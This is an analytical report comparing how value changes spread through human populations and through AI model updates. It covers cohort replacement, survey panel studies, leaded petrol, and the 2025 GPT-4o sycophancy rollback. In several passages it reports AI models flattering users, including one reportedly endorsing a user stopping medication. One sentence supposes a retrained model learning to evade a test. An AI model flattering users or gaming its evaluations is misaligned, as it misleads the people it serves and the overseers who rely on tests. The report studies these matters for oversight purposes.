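# How fast changes of values spread in people and in AI models, and the time left to notice mistakes

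## How fast a change of values spreads and what it takes to notice a mistake

People and AI models both have dispositions, which are lasting tendencies to judge, feel or act in a certain way, such as honesty or a habit of flattering people. A value change is a change in the dispositions that determine what a person or model treats as good, acceptable or important. Value changes usually take decades to spread through a human population, and much of the spread comes from cohort replacement, in which people born later, who think differently, gradually replace people born earlier. In a day or two, an AI company can change the dispositions of a model that hundreds of millions of people use. If people have caught their moral mistakes mainly because the mistakes spread slowly, AI developers may need a substitute for that slowness. The obvious candidate is staged deployment, in which a developer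 releases a model to small groups first and widens access only if no fault appears.

If a disposition can be introduced only by altering embryos, it can enter a population only through births. No clinic can do this for values today, but in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which a clinic fertilises the egg outside the body, gives a rough idea of how fast such a change could spread. The first IVF baby was born in 1978, and *Total IVF births soar to more than 13 million* (Lyne, 2025) reported an estimate of 13 to 17 million IVF births by 2024, about 0.2% of the world's population after 46 years. In the United States, IVF and related techniques accounted for one in 37 births in 2022, according to USAFacts' *How many IVF babies are born in the US?* An enhancement that fertile couples also wanted might spread faster, but the birth rate would still limit it. In a stable population where people live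 80 years, births replace 1.25% of the population a year. Even if every newborn had the new disposition from the first day, it would take 40 years to reach half the population, and everyone over 40 would still lack it.

A model update has no such ceiling. In April 2025 OpenAI, the company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, took two days to roll out a version of its GPT-4o model that flattered users far more than the company had intended (OpenAI, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, 2025). ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. An update can spread this fast because a model is a file of numbers, and the developer's servers all run copies of it. Jason Clinton of Anthropic, a rival developer, said that every part of the system running his company's model Claude loads the same file, which never changes once loaded (quoted in Willison,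 2024). When a developer replaces the file, the model's disposition changes wherever that file runs, and the old version stays in use only if the developer keeps it running.

This uniformity has limits. Anthropic lets businesses that build on Claude adjust its default behaviour within bounds, so the same disposition can show up differently in a customer-service app and in a plain chat window. Developers also run several models at once. Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026) describes an update of 29 October 2026 that made GPT-6 Luna, the model behind free ChatGPT, terser and less flattering. The update applied to the free and Go plans and to people who use ChatGPT without logging in, while Plus and Pro subscribers kept their main model. Even so, a single decision gave a very large group of people the same new version.

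### Four intervals

It is easy to talk about "speed" here as if it were one quantity. At least four intervals matter, and they can come apart.

- **Spread time** is the time a change takes to reach most of the population, or most deployments of a model.
- **Harm latency** is the time between exposure to a change and the first visible harm.
- **Detection delay** runs from the start of the spread until the people able to correct the mistake recognise it.
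- **Correction delay** runs from that recognition until they have undone the change.

How long a harm takes to show depends on the kind of harm, and releasing something faster does not shorten that time. If a clinic made children unusually trusting, nobody would learn much about the harm until the children were old enough to sign contracts and choose business partners. *The Biosingularity Alignment Problem Seems Harder than AI Alignment* (Beren, 2025) puts the lag between creating genetically altered babies and measuring how they turned out at about 20 years. A chatbot's flattery is visible in its first reply. But if a chatbot gradually made its users worse at tolerating disagreement, the effect might take a year or more to show, and all its users would have been exposed in the meantime.

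Detection delay is usually longer than harm latency, because once a harm is visible, someone still has to trace it to its cause, and that person must be able to act or to persuade those who can. The delay can be shorter when people foresee a harm and stop the change before anyone suffers.

How far a mistake spreads before anyone notices it depends on how fast it spreads and how long it takes to detect. If a change spreads evenly and takes *F* years to reach everyone it will reach, a mistake noticed after *D* years has reached a fraction *D*/*F* of them, or all of them if *D* is larger than *F*. For a disposition that all newborns have from some date on, *F* is 80 years, so when a mistake is noticed after 30 years, more than 60% of the population is still unaffected. For a model update, *F* is two days, so a mistake noticed after three days has already reached everyone.

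### What "mistaken" can mean

All this assumes that some value changes are mistakes. As a working definition that avoids first settling which moral theory is right, a value change is mistaken if informed people who have not undergone it would reject it once they saw its effects.

The simpler definition, a move away from the true values, is hard to use even for someone who believes in true values. Moral realists hold that there are moral facts independent of what anyone thinks. But as *The Specification Trap* (2025) points out, realist theories disagree radically about what those facts are, and there is no agreed way to tell whether a set of values matches them or only reflects a biased sample of human behaviour. Constructivists hold that moral truths are whatever a suitable procedure of reasoning would produce, but someone has to specify that procedure, which raises the same doubt about whether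 the procedure is right.

Present-day values are no better as a standard. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) notes that if the ancient Greeks had had powerful AI systems, they might have built in many values that people now find unethical. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) says that moral catastrophes may be happening now without our recognising them. Beren notes that almost every historical society would have regarded today's values as a massive regression. People today see progress instead, but there is no neutral standard to judge by and no other history to compare with ours.

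The working definition requires less than any of these. It requires effects that people can observe and an unchanged observer, meaning a person, group, society or older model that has not undergone the change and can judge it from outside. The observer must be unchanged because a change of values also alters how one judges that change. For example, someone whom a drug has made indifferent to cruelty will report that the drug is fine.

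A real weakness of the definition is that observers whose values haven't changed can still be wrong. Informed defenders of slavery watched abolition happen and went on rejecting it, so the definition, read literally, would count abolition as a mistake. The label is most reliable when people who disagree about most moral questions all reject the change, each for their own reasons, and least reliable when the rejection comes from one group with something to lose. Cases with mixed effects are also unclear. Infobae reports that, by OpenAI's own measurements, the less flattering Luna made more factual errors than its predecessor on all six metrics, and its score on a set of health questions fell from 50.4 to 48.2 out of 100. The errors are a loss of accuracy, not a change of values, but they came with the drop in flattery, and well-informed users could easily disagree about whether they wanted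 the two together.

### The argument from slowness

The starting premise is that people are bad at telling in advance which value changes are mistakes and mostly have to see the effects. If so, the state of the world when the effects become visible is what matters, and it is much better if the change has spread slowly.

There is time to notice a mistake in people because early adopters live through the delay before harm appears while most people have yet to adopt the change. In *Embryo selection for cognitive enhancement*, Shulman and Bostrom (2014) expected selection among embryos for intelligence to have significant but probably not drastic effects over 50 years, with large effects building up over several generations. They also thought that eggs and sperm grown from stem cells could make the changes much larger. Their subject was intelligence, but selection for values would take generations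 in the same way. Beren, who is otherwise pessimistic about altering humans, grants that the first cohorts would work as a fire alarm, because their birth would start a 10-to-20-year clock and some evidence about their behaviour would come in before it ran out.

Slow spread also leaves a comparison group. If a tenth of 20-year-olds have a new disposition, they have lived through the same recessions, schools and wars as the rest, so a difference between the two groups is some evidence of the disposition's effect. This evidence is weak on its own, because parents who choose a new procedure will differ from parents who don't, probably in income and education among other things. But it is better than comparing this decade with the last one, because many other things also changed between the two decades.

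The third benefit is political, because the people who have not changed are mostly older, and older people run the courts, legislatures, companies and clinics. They judge the newcomers by dispositions the change has not affected, and they have the power to stop it. If everyone changes before a mistake is noticed, there may be nobody left who considers it a mistake.

A model update reaches everyone before any harm that takes more than a few days to appear can be seen. The developer also removes the old version from its servers, so it can compare this week with last week, but not two groups during the same week. An older model could serve as an unchanged observer if anyone still ran it, but it might have the same fault as the new one. OpenAI describes training its models partly on example responses written by existing models, so a fault can be shared by successive generations, meaning the trained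 versions in a developer's series. This argument implies that a mistake in a model spreads further than a human one before anyone notices it, and that there are fewer unchanged observers and comparison groups to help people notice it.

The part about observers seems overstated. The update changes the model, but the 500 million people talking to it are the same as they were on Wednesday, and many of them can recognise absurd flattery. The argument is stronger for changes that affect users slowly, or that users like, because the users' judgment then shifts along with the model. Users can also only complain about the model, since the developer decides whether to withdraw it.

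### The argument from rollback

The opposing view is that slowness seems valuable only because people cannot undo changes to people, whereas a developer can undo changes to a model. A rollback replaces a released model version with the previous one, and OpenAI's full rollback of GPT-4o took about 24 hours. Such withdrawals have become fairly common in the industry. In *Big Tech keeps shipping AI features it has to yank days later*, Stan (2026) reported on companies pulling AI features within days of launch.

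Beren gives the fullest version of the case. A developer can pause a model, return it to any saved state, and train copies of it differently from the same starting point. If the developer finds a bad disposition, it can go back and retrain the model as often as necessary, or try to edit the model directly. No one can save the state of a human brain and restore it later. All copies of a model are also identical, so one repair works for every copy, whereas altered people would differ from one another and each would need a separate repair.

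Correcting a mistake in people also raises the question of what is permissible. Beren imagines that 10% of a batch of genetically enhanced people are brilliant sociopaths plotting to take over. He says the options would be to execute them, imprison them for life, or attempt some kind of forced re-education, and he thinks this leads toward dystopia. Inheritance makes the problem worse. McConnell and Blasimme (2024) explain that an edit made at the start of embryonic life enters the germline, the cells that give rise to eggs and sperm, and so passes to later generations. Bates (2020), arguing against heritable editing, concluded that if it went wrong there would be no ethically sound way to stop the consequences. The correction delay is therefore the rest of the changed person's life, and it has no clear end if the change is heritable.

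On this view, slow spread makes an irreversible process tolerable but isn't needed for a reversible one. Fast spread also has an advantage, because the channel that carries a fault to everyone in two days carries the repair just as fast, and would do the same for a moral improvement. A population that renews itself at 1.25% a year is slow to take up good changes as well as bad ones. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* recommends changing the goals of AI systems as people identify moral mistakes, while warning against letting those goals drift unintentionally.

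A one-day correction delay helps only once somebody has recognised the fault, so the argument depends on a short detection delay, which rollback does not provide. Beren concedes in passing that when a developer retrains a model until a bad disposition stops appearing, either the disposition has gone or the model has learned to get past the test. Developers who publish a model's weights (the numbers in the file) cannot recall the copies that others have downloaded. Rollback also cannot undo decisions that users have already acted on. Infobae recalls a Reddit user who said that the flattering GPT-4o had backed their decision to stop taking a medicine.

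### A worked comparison

Some invented numbers help to see how the intervals combine. They are illustrative only, and nobody should read them as a forecast.

A hypothetical country has 100 million people and 1.25 million births a year, and everyone lives to exactly 80. Clinics start giving 10% of each birth cohort a new disposition, which is 125,000 children a year. After 30 years the country recognises that this was a mistake, and the clinics stop the same day. By then 3.75 million people have the disposition. They are aged 0 to 30, and 15 on average, so they have lived about 56 million person-years and will live about 244 million more. With *b* changed births a year, a detection delay of *D* years and lives of *L* years, changed people live *bD*²/2 person-years before the mistake is noticed and *bD*(*L* − *D*/2) afterwards. The total is *bDL*, here 300 million person-years. This total holds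 only if the disposition does not pass to children. If it does, the total has no obvious limit.

By comparison, a faulty model with 500 million weekly users that stays in service for four days, including the rollback, exposes people to the fault for at most 2 billion user-days, or about 5.5 million user-years. Four days is roughly how long the GPT-4o episode lasted. The figure is an upper bound because a weekly user may open the chatbot only once that week and miss the fault.

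| | Disposition spread by births | Faulty model |
|---|---|---|
| Time until notice or withdrawal | 30 years until notice | 4 days until withdrawal |
| Number reached by then | 3.75 million changed people | up to 500 million users |
| Exposure up to then | 56 million person-years | at most 5.5 million user-years |
| Exposure afterwards | 244 million person-years | none from the withdrawn version |

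The model reached more than a hundred times as many people but produced less than a fiftieth of the exposure. The two columns count different things, so this doesn't mean the faulty model was fifty times less bad. A person-year, on the left, is a year lived by someone who has the disposition and who votes, works and brings up children with it all day long. A user-year, on the right, is made up of days on which someone could have met a model with the disposition, perhaps for ten minutes, and may have kept their own values. The left column leaves out everyone who has to deal with the changed people. A fair comparison would need either the number of people affected by the 3.75 million or the number of users whom the model changed permanently, and the example includes neither.

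We can vary the assumptions within each column, where the units are the same. If the country could painlessly change its 3.75 million people back on the day it noticed, the total would fall from 300 million to 56 million person-years, a cut of about four-fifths. If they stayed changed but the country noticed after 10 years instead of 30, there would be 1.25 million changed people and the total would be 100 million person-years, a cut of two-thirds. In this example, being able to undo the change reduces the total somewhat more than noticing it 20 years sooner, so total harm depends on reversibility at least as much as on speed.

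The figures in the model column depend heavily on the four days. If the fault goes unnoticed for 41 days, the upper bound on exposure passes 56 million user-years, and after about seven months it passes 300 million, even if the rollback still takes one day. Four days is plausible for a fault that irritates people from the first reply, but there is no particular reason to expect it for a fault that users enjoy or one whose harm takes a year to appear.

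The disagreement between the two arguments depends on three factual questions. The first is whether human values change slowly. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* mentions that moral attitudes on numerous issues have shifted within the past few decades, which is quick if such change has to wait for one generation to replace another. The second is whether slow change helps people notice mistakes. It gives them time to look, but also time to get used to what they see, whereas after a sudden change they still remember what came before. Leaded petrol and eugenic sterilisation in the United States both lasted for decades, and there are records of when people objected and when anyone with power listened. The third is whether releasing a model in stages can provide what slow change provided. An A/B test, in which some users get the new version and others keep the old one, creates a comparison group.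 A soak period, a fixed time for which a new version stays with a small group before it goes further, gives people time, though in practice far less than 30 years. Whether anyone involved still has the old values and is able to say no depends on who runs the process.

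## How changed attitudes spread through a human population

The claim that human values change slowly depends mostly on whether adults keep the attitudes they formed when young. If they do, a population's values can change only through cohort replacement, which takes decades. The whole population could change within a few years if adults often changed their minds permanently. Sociologists have interviewed the same people repeatedly and found that lasting changes are rare on most subjects.

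### Ryder's account of cohort replacement

*The Cohort as a Concept in the Study of Social Change* (Ryder 1985, first published in 1965) describes how a society can change even if none of its members do. A cohort is a group of people who went through the same event, most often birth, in the same period. Norman Ryder, a demographer, called the constant arrival of new cohorts and departure of old ones "demographic metabolism". New cohorts arrive without their elders' habits and grow up with different schools, jobs and wars, so they may settle on different attitudes. As they come to outnumber the older cohorts, the population's average attitude changes.

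Ryder thought that population turnover made up for adults' limited flexibility. *Demographic Metabolism* (Lutz, 2012) quotes his remark that a society of immortals would resemble "a stagnant pond". Ryder saw each new cohort as both a threat to stability and an opportunity, and did not claim that the resulting changes would be improvements. Lutz doubts that a society of immortals would stagnate. Adults can keep learning, so researchers have to measure the role of turnover separately for each characteristic. For example, a person's highest level of education rarely changes after early adulthood, but their opinions might.

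In a stable population where everyone lives to 80, adults aged 18 to 79 make up 62 yearly cohorts, so new adults replace about 1.6% of the adult population each year. The average attitude changes by less than that, because the change also depends on how much the new adults differ from those who die. If 80% of new adults accept something and 50% of those who die accepted it, acceptance rises by about half a percentage point a year, or 10 points in 20 years.

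### Settled dispositions and active updating

Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, compared two models of how someone answers the same question every two years. In the settled dispositions model, each adult has a baseline that formed before the study began, and every answer is that baseline plus some temporary influence, such as the week's news or a misread question. In the active updating model, each answer starts from the previous one, and any change lasts until something else shifts the answer again. A lasting change counts as updating even if the reason for it was bad.

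Two interviews can't separate the models. If a woman supports a policy in 2006 and opposes it in 2008, she may have changed her mind, or she may have given an untypical answer on either occasion. A third interview in 2010 helps. If she has a fixed baseline, her two earlier answers are equally good evidence of it, and the best guess for 2010 uses their average. If she really changed her mind, the 2008 answer has replaced the 2006 one, which is no further use. Kiley and Vaisey combined both possibilities in one equation:

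expected *y*₃ = α + φβ*y*₂ + (1 − φ)β*y*₁

The *y*s are a person's answers in the three waves of interviews, and α is a constant. β measures how well the two earlier answers predict the last one, and it would be near 0 if people answered at random. φ is the weight on the more recent of those two. If dispositions are settled, φ is 0.5, and it rises towards 1 as lasting changes become more important.

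The data came from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults, which interviewed three panels between 2006 and 2014, each three times over about four years. Kiley and Vaisey tested 183 items, from abortion and race to churchgoing and drinking in bars. For 75 of them, about 40%, the equation fit the data better with φ fixed at 0.5, so there was no sign of lasting change. Most estimates of φ were between 0.5 and 0.6.

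In one of Kiley and Vaisey's examples, the survey asked whether a woman pregnant by rape should be able to get a legal abortion, and 2,259 people answered in all three waves. Between the first and second waves, 257 of them switched answers. If all these switches had been temporary, about half of the switchers, or 129 people, should have given the new answer again in the third wave, but 147 did. Kiley and Vaisey treat the surplus of 18 people, less than 1% of the sample, as the evidence of lasting change.

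The surplus of 18 probably undercounts the people who changed for good. If 37 people had changed for good and the other 220 had split evenly, the total would also be 147, so the surplus is consistent with about 37 lasting changes, or 1.6% of the sample. That share is still small, and Kiley and Vaisey estimated that most items showed lasting change in under 1% of the sample, and none in more than 5%.

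But small shares over two years can add up. Suppose 1% of adults change their minds for good every two years, all in the same direction. Opinion then moves by 10 points in 20 years, as much as replacement produced in the example above with a 30-point gap between the people arriving and the people leaving. In practice people change in both directions, and the changes partly cancel out. Still, the fact that lasting change is rare in any one panel doesn't show that replacement accounts for nearly all the change over a generation.

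Lasting change was more common in things that other people or institutions help to keep in place, such as party membership and churchgoing, than in private opinions. It also appeared when a question's wording stayed the same but its subject changed. For example, φ for confidence in the executive branch was 0.95 in the 2008–2012 panel because the president had changed between the first two interviews. Of the 108 items with some sign of updating, only 22 differed by age, and in most of these younger people updated more. Identifying as liberal or conservative was among the attitudes that showed no lasting change after age 30.

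### How far the panel evidence goes

Vaisey and Kiley then tried a different method on the same questions in *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data* (2021). They analysed each panel separately, which gave 536 combinations of item and panel. For each combination, they fitted four versions of active updating and two of settled dispositions to all three waves, then compared the best version of each. The new method could use data from people who answered the same way twice and then switched. Such data added little information under their 2020 equation, which only predicts the third answer.

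Settled dispositions fitted better in 71% of the combinations and active updating in 16%, and the rest were inconclusive. Of the items in all three panels, 69 favoured settled dispositions every time. The only three that always favoured updating were reading a newspaper, going to a bar, and having a gun at home. Gun ownership is a useful check on the method, since someone who buys a gun normally still has it two years later.

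The method could also favour the updating model even if only a few people had changed durably. The result is therefore strong evidence that most American adults did not durably change most of these attitudes during the study. It is weaker evidence about a whole lifetime, because a view that shifts gradually over 20 years may hardly move in four. Vaisey and Kiley also say that neither method can measure what proportion of people changed, so the figures of 1% and 5% are rough indications at best.

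Measurement error is another difficulty, because a careless answer looks exactly like a temporary change of mind and pulls φ towards 0.5. The 2020 equation would also miss a shift that moved everyone equally, since the constant α would absorb it. The later paper partly addresses this problem, because a very simple model with fixed baselines and no change in the average fitted 83% of the combinations acceptably. But the model would probably still fit if the average drifted by a point or two over four years, and drift at that rate would matter a great deal over 40 years.

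A "settled" attitude isn't necessarily firmly held. Kiley and Vaisey found answers about race so inconsistent that they hesitated to call them settled or updating. Survey answers are also only a rough guide to people's dispositions. People can keep giving the same answer about equality while treating their neighbours differently, and researchers couldn't detect this from these interviews.

Some evidence counts against the idea that older people's attitudes never change. Danigelis and two co-authors (2007) compared how much cohorts changed at different ages, and found that those aged 60 and over often changed more than those aged 18 to 39, mostly towards tolerance. This evidence is not conclusive, because a cohort's average can change without anyone changing their mind, for example if its more tolerant members live longer.

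### Eight countries over four decades

To study a longer period, Restrepo Ochoa and Vaisey (2024), in *Opinions on hard-to-discuss topics change more via cohort replacement*, used World Values Survey data from 1981 to 2020. They analyzed 56 questions in Argentina, Australia, Canada, Japan, Mexico, South Africa, Sweden and the United States. A new sample of people answers the same questions in each wave, so researchers cannot follow individuals, but they can check whether people born in the same years answer differently over time.

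The statistic τ compares two models of the answers to each item. The first predicts a person's answer from birth cohort alone, and the second also lets each cohort's average move in a straight line over the years. τ is the variance explained by the first model divided by the variance explained by the second. In artificial examples, τ was 0.98 when cohorts never changed their views, 0.72 when cohorts differed and also moved together, and 0.07 when nearly all the change happened within cohorts.

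Answers to most questions changed little in four decades. Some did change for reasons that affected people of all ages, such as confidence in the courts in Argentina around the trials of the military dictatorship. To find out how the questions differed, Restrepo Ochoa and Vaisey asked 802 people, about 100 in each country, how hard most of their compatriots would find it to discuss each one. Abortion, euthanasia and suicide ranked near the top in most places. The harder a topic was to discuss, the more its change tended to come from differences between cohorts, but harder topics did not clearly change more or less overall.

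The effect was small, and the 802 people were not a representative sample. One possible explanation is that views on sensitive topics are so central to people's outlook that they won't reconsider them. Another is that people rarely hear what others think because nobody brings the subject up. The data can't distinguish between these explanations, but do suggest that replacement matters most for questions where a moral mistake would be serious.

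### Attitudes to homosexuality

Attitudes to homosexuality are the best-known case in which many adults changed their minds. The General Social Survey panels had six items on gay rights, and Kiley and Vaisey found signs of lasting change in all six. They had expected this because, between 2006 and 2014, Barack Obama and other leading Democrats endorsed same-sex marriage, some Republicans followed, and the subject was constantly in the news. Support for legalising marijuana also rose in those years, but the signs of lasting change in individuals were much weaker, so most of that rise probably came from younger generations replacing older ones.

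In 1996, 27% of Americans told Gallup, an American polling company, that the law should recognise same-sex marriages. In 2022, 71% did, a rise of 44 points in 26 years, or about 1.7 points a year. At the turnover of 1.6% a year in the example above, newcomers would replace about 42% of adults in that time. Replacement alone would fall slightly short of the rise even if everyone who died had opposed same-sex marriage and everyone who came of age supported it. Immigration makes real turnover somewhat higher, but the views of young and old never differed that much, so a lot of adults must have changed their minds.

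Over 40% of American adults supported a law against interracial marriage in 1972. Three decades later, so few did that the General Social Survey dropped the question. Newcomers to the adult population would replace about 48% of adults in 30 years, so this turnover could in principle explain nearly all of the fall in support, although it probably didn't.

In the international data, young and old people differed a great deal in their attitudes to homosexuality, and both groups changed their views. Of the 56 items that Restrepo Ochoa and Vaisey studied, whether homosexuality is justifiable showed the most consistently large change across countries. They attribute most of it to differences between cohorts, which seems to contradict the story about same-sex marriage. But their measure, τ, is a share of the explained differences among respondents, not a share of the change in the national average.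 For the United States it was about 0.67, a little below the 0.72 of their artificial example in which every cohort moved. They conclude that change within cohorts played a considerable part, and for Sweden they describe the two contributions as fairly equal.

There are signs of a partial reversal. In Gallup's 2025 poll, overall support was 68%, within the margin of error of the peak, but support among Republicans had fallen to 41%, from 55% in 2022. Newcomers replace only about 5% of adults in three years, so turnover cannot explain a 14-point drop. Some Republicans may have changed their minds back. Other people may have started or stopped calling themselves Republicans, since party identification was one of the attitudes that showed the most lasting change in the General Social Survey panels. We cannot distinguish these explanations with polls that question different people each year,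 and figures for a single party come from small samples.

Human values usually change slowly, but adults can durably change theirs within a decade or two when an issue stays in the news and leaders they trust take a side. Even this fast case took decades to finish. Public attention is limited, so change this fast can probably happen on only a few issues at a time.

### What corrects a mistake

Slow change is useful only if something corrects the mistakes. Generations living side by side may do this for one another. Older people have seen earlier enthusiasms fail and can resist a bad new idea, while younger people can drop a bad custom that their elders no longer notice. *Cohort Change*, an encyclopedia article, describes the arrival of new cohorts as an opportunity for a society to rethink people's roles, rights and responsibilities. The generations can correct one another even if neither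 is wiser, as long as they tend to make different mistakes.

The panel studies support part of this view. If most adults keep their dispositions, any slow change leaves many observers unchanged, even decades later. This holds even for a change nobody chose, such as the one that lead in petrol may have caused in children, as long as the older people grew up without the lead.

The same stability makes mistakes hard to undo. Suppose everyone who comes of age over 30 years acquires a mistaken attitude, and then society recognises the mistake and stops teaching it. The people who hold it are then aged 18 to 47 and make up 48% of adults. If they never change their minds and everyone lives to 80, their share doesn't begin to fall for another 32 years, and the last of them dies 62 years after the mistake was recognised. In reality people die at all ages, so the decline would be smoother but still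 slow. If values spread only by replacement, people have decades to notice a mistake but also need decades to correct it. Persuading adults can correct a mistake faster, but it can also spread a new one faster.

To correct each other by argument, generations also have to talk. The results on sensitive topics are discouraging, because the attitudes people find hardest to discuss are the ones whose change depends most on younger generations replacing older ones. But older people can block a change without discussing it, so they might still act as a check.

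Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, thinks harmful norms were corrected mostly by selection among varied cultures, rather than by reasoning. In his view, people are bad at judging deep norms by reasoning because the effects take generations to appear and there are few large cultures to compare. There used to be very many small cultures with different norms, and those whose norms worked badly shrank, lost wars, starved or copied more successful neighbours. Harmful norms could therefore disappear without anyone understanding why they were harmful.

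Hanson argues that modern conditions have weakened this process in four ways. Cultures have merged into a few large ones, so there is less variety. Peace, wealth and medicine let cultures with harmful norms survive, so selection is weaker. The environment changes faster, so old norms go out of date sooner. And cultures now change their own norms faster, often at the urging of activists whom people admire for it. He thinks the result is cultural drift, in which norms change with little to correct them. His main example is the fall in birth rates. He also cites species and companies as evidence, saying that innovation in both is faster when the units are smaller, which suggests that competition between units matters more than improvement within them.

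The analogy between cultures and species is open to question, because people can copy another culture's custom without their own culture dying out first, whereas a species cannot copy another's traits. Some useful practices also seem to have developed inside cultures. Making bitter cassava safe to eat, for example, takes many steps, and it is hard to believe that communities died out one after another until one got every step right. And variety among groups gives little protection if they copy each other's mistakes, as American states did with eugenic laws.

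A more basic problem is that Hanson judges value changes by a different standard from this report's. He asks whether a norm helps a culture survive and grow, while this report asks whether informed observers whose values hadn't changed would reject the norm's effects. A culture that conquers and enslaves its neighbours may do very well by Hanson's standard, and selection would then spread a mistake instead of correcting it. Low birth rates could also end a culture whose members all approve of how they live. Hanson could correctly reply that values which don't survive have no influence on the future, but that doesn't make the surviving values good.

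The surveys show that some observers keep their values while other people's change. The view about generations depends on this, and Hanson's argument is compatible with it. The surveys also cast some doubt on his claim that cultures now change their norms quickly, since most of the 56 items moved little in 40 years. But the data begin in 1981, so they can't show whether change was slower two centuries earlier, and the survey items may not include the norms he worries about most. Attitudes to homosexuality changed consistently across countries, which fits his claim that variety is shrinking, but fits equally well with people in different places discovering, for similar reasons, that their old view was wrong.

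The surveys cannot show which process corrects mistakes. A four-year panel in one country contains no competition between cultures, and the eight-country data contain no case of a culture failing because of its norms. More interviews of the same kind would not help much, because a survey records what people think, not whether they are right. It also doesn't record when somebody recognised a mistake or how long the people in charge took to act. That information has to come from the history of particular cases.

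## Leaded petrol: a change in character noticed decades late

For much of the twentieth century, most petrol contained lead, and children breathed it in from car exhaust. Lead damages the developing brain, and some studies suggest that it also made those children slightly less considerate, less reliable and more anxious as adults. If so, this change in character was accidental, and it spread no faster than cohort replacement, as new generations grew up with the fumes, so people had plenty of time to notice the mistake.

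### A century of leaded petrol

In 1921 chemists at General Motors discovered that a lead compound improved engine performance, according to Chemistry World. The UN Environment Programme's *Era of leaded petrol over* (2021) dates its use in petrol from 1922. Warnings came almost at once. In 1924 dozens of workers at a Standard Oil refinery went to hospital and five died after convulsions. The Environmental Defense Fund, an American campaign group, says that the Ethyl company began selling lead additives in 1925 despite protests from public health experts, and insisted for years that leaded petrol was safe. By the 1970s almost all petrol in the world contained lead.

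In that decade epidemiologists linked raised lead levels in children's blood to lower IQ and disturbed behaviour, and then identified petrol as the main source. According to *Did the elimination of lead from petrol reduce crime in the USA* (Hall, 2013), the lead industry replied that lead did harm only at the very high levels found in poisoning cases, that the body could get rid of smaller amounts, and that children got most of their lead from paint. The industry also described lead poisoning as a disease of poverty that affected the minority of children who swallowed lead.

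The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA, 1973) set the first American limits, allowing refineries an average of 1.7 grams of lead per gallon by July 1975 and 0.6 grams by July 1978. Blood lead in American children fell steeply as the lead in petrol fell, which Hall notes made it hard for the industry to keep blaming other sources. EPA (1985) cut the limit for leaded petrol from 1.1 to 0.1 grams per gallon, effective at the start of 1986, and a complete ban for motor vehicles took effect on 1 January 1996. Many poorer countries took longer, and Algeria was the last country to stop, in July 2021.

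### Personality before and after the phase-out

The first large study of lead and adult personality appeared in the same month. Schwaba, Bleidorn and colleagues (2021), in *The impact of childhood lead exposure on adult personality*, used online questionnaire answers from more than 1.5 million people, about 1.2 million of them in the United States. People rated how well statements such as "I am someone who tends to be lazy" described them, and the researchers used these ratings to score five broad personality traits. Schwaba (2021), in *Lead exposure during childhood may influence adult personality*, describes agreeableness as compassion and respectfulness, conscientiousness as organisation and responsibility, and neuroticism as a tendency toward anxiety, depression and hostility.

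Schwaba and colleagues matched these scores to the amount of lead in the air where people grew up. Americans from counties with more lead were less agreeable and less conscientious as adults. Younger participants from those counties were also more neurotic, but the American sample as a whole showed no clear link between lead and neuroticism. Europeans from areas with more lead were less agreeable and more neurotic, but not less conscientious. Schwaba attributes this mismatch to cultural differences. That may be right, but conscientiousness showed the largest effect in the American data, so the lack of a similar result in Europe weakens the evidence.

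People in high-lead counties may differ from others for reasons unrelated to lead, so Schwaba and colleagues also compared people within counties. They found the year each county's air lead peaked (1973 on average) and compared people born after the peak with people born before it, adjusting for age. Those born after the peak were more conscientious by 0.22 standard deviations, more agreeable by 0.09 and less neurotic by 0.05. A shift of 0.22 would move someone from the middle of the population to about the 59th percentile, and a shift of 0.05 to the 52nd.

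The weakness of this comparison is that people born after the peak were mostly born in later years than the people they were compared with. Contraception, abortion law, child-rearing and women's careers were changing in the same years, and any of them could have affected how children turned out. Schwaba and colleagues acknowledged this, writing that the before-and-after results were "not discriminable from pure cohort effects".

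### Separating lead from year of birth

In principle, the effect of lead can be separated from that of nationwide changes, because lead did not peak everywhere in the same year. Of two people born in 1974, one might come from a county where air lead peaked in 1970 and the other from a county where it peaked in 1977. Both grew up with the same national laws and fashions, but only the first was born after the local peak. If lead shapes character, people like the first should on average be a little more conscientious than people like the second.

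Fraas, Lutter and colleagues (2025), in *What Are the Effects of Early Childhood Exposure to Environmental Lead*, made this comparison with the same data. They gave every birth year its own average and checked whether lead still predicted personality. The difference in conscientiousness fell from 0.217 standard deviations to 0.002, and in agreeableness from 0.088 to 0.008. Only a small effect on neuroticism remained, less than a third of its former size. The estimates were as precise as before, so a noisier method does not explain the drop.

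This seriously weakens the American result, but it doesn't show that lead had no effect on character. Someone born a year after the local peak breathed nearly as much lead as someone born a year before it, so the comparison is between two groups with similar exposure. The records of air lead also had gaps, which Schwaba and colleagues filled with estimates. Errors in such estimates tend to make real effects harder to detect, especially when the analysis relies on small differences in timing between counties.

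Another result suggests that the data cannot settle the matter. When Fraas and colleagues used the amount of lead during childhood instead of the date of the peak, and again gave each birth year its own average, people exposed to more lead came out very slightly more agreeable and less neurotic. Lead is unlikely to improve character. The analysis probably missed some other difference in high-lead counties that was large enough to outweigh an effect of this size.

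*Effects of Early Childhood Exposure to Ambient Lead and Particulate Matter* (Fraas, Lutter and colleagues, 2023), an earlier working paper by largely the same team, reached a different answer with a different measure of lead. The team estimated lead emissions from vehicles in each county from 1969 to 1981 and matched them to the personality scores of 130,000 adults. After adjusting for county and birth cohort, they still found that people exposed to more lead in their first five years tended to be less agreeable. The evidence for lower conscientiousness and higher neuroticism was weaker. So even after adjusting for birth cohort, the answer seems to depend on how researchers measure lead.

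### Children born in the same year

A much smaller study in New Zealand avoids the cohort problem because everyone in it was born in Dunedin between April 1972 and March 1973. Researchers took blood from 579 of these children at age 11 and followed them until they were 38. *Association of Childhood Lead Exposure With Adult Personality Traits* (Reuben, Schaefer and colleagues, 2019) compares each child's blood lead with how people who knew them well described them as adults.

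Another advantage of the study is that rich and poor children in Dunedin had practically the same levels of lead. In American cities, lead exposure often goes with poverty, which can affect character by itself. Reuben and colleagues also adjusted for family background, the mother's IQ and mental illness in the family. An extra 5 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood, roughly one standard deviation among these children, went with slightly higher neuroticism and slightly lower agreeableness and conscientiousness.

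The table gives the three sets of results in standard deviations. All three columns show differences associated with *less* lead, so the Dunedin signs are the reverse of those Reuben and colleagues published.

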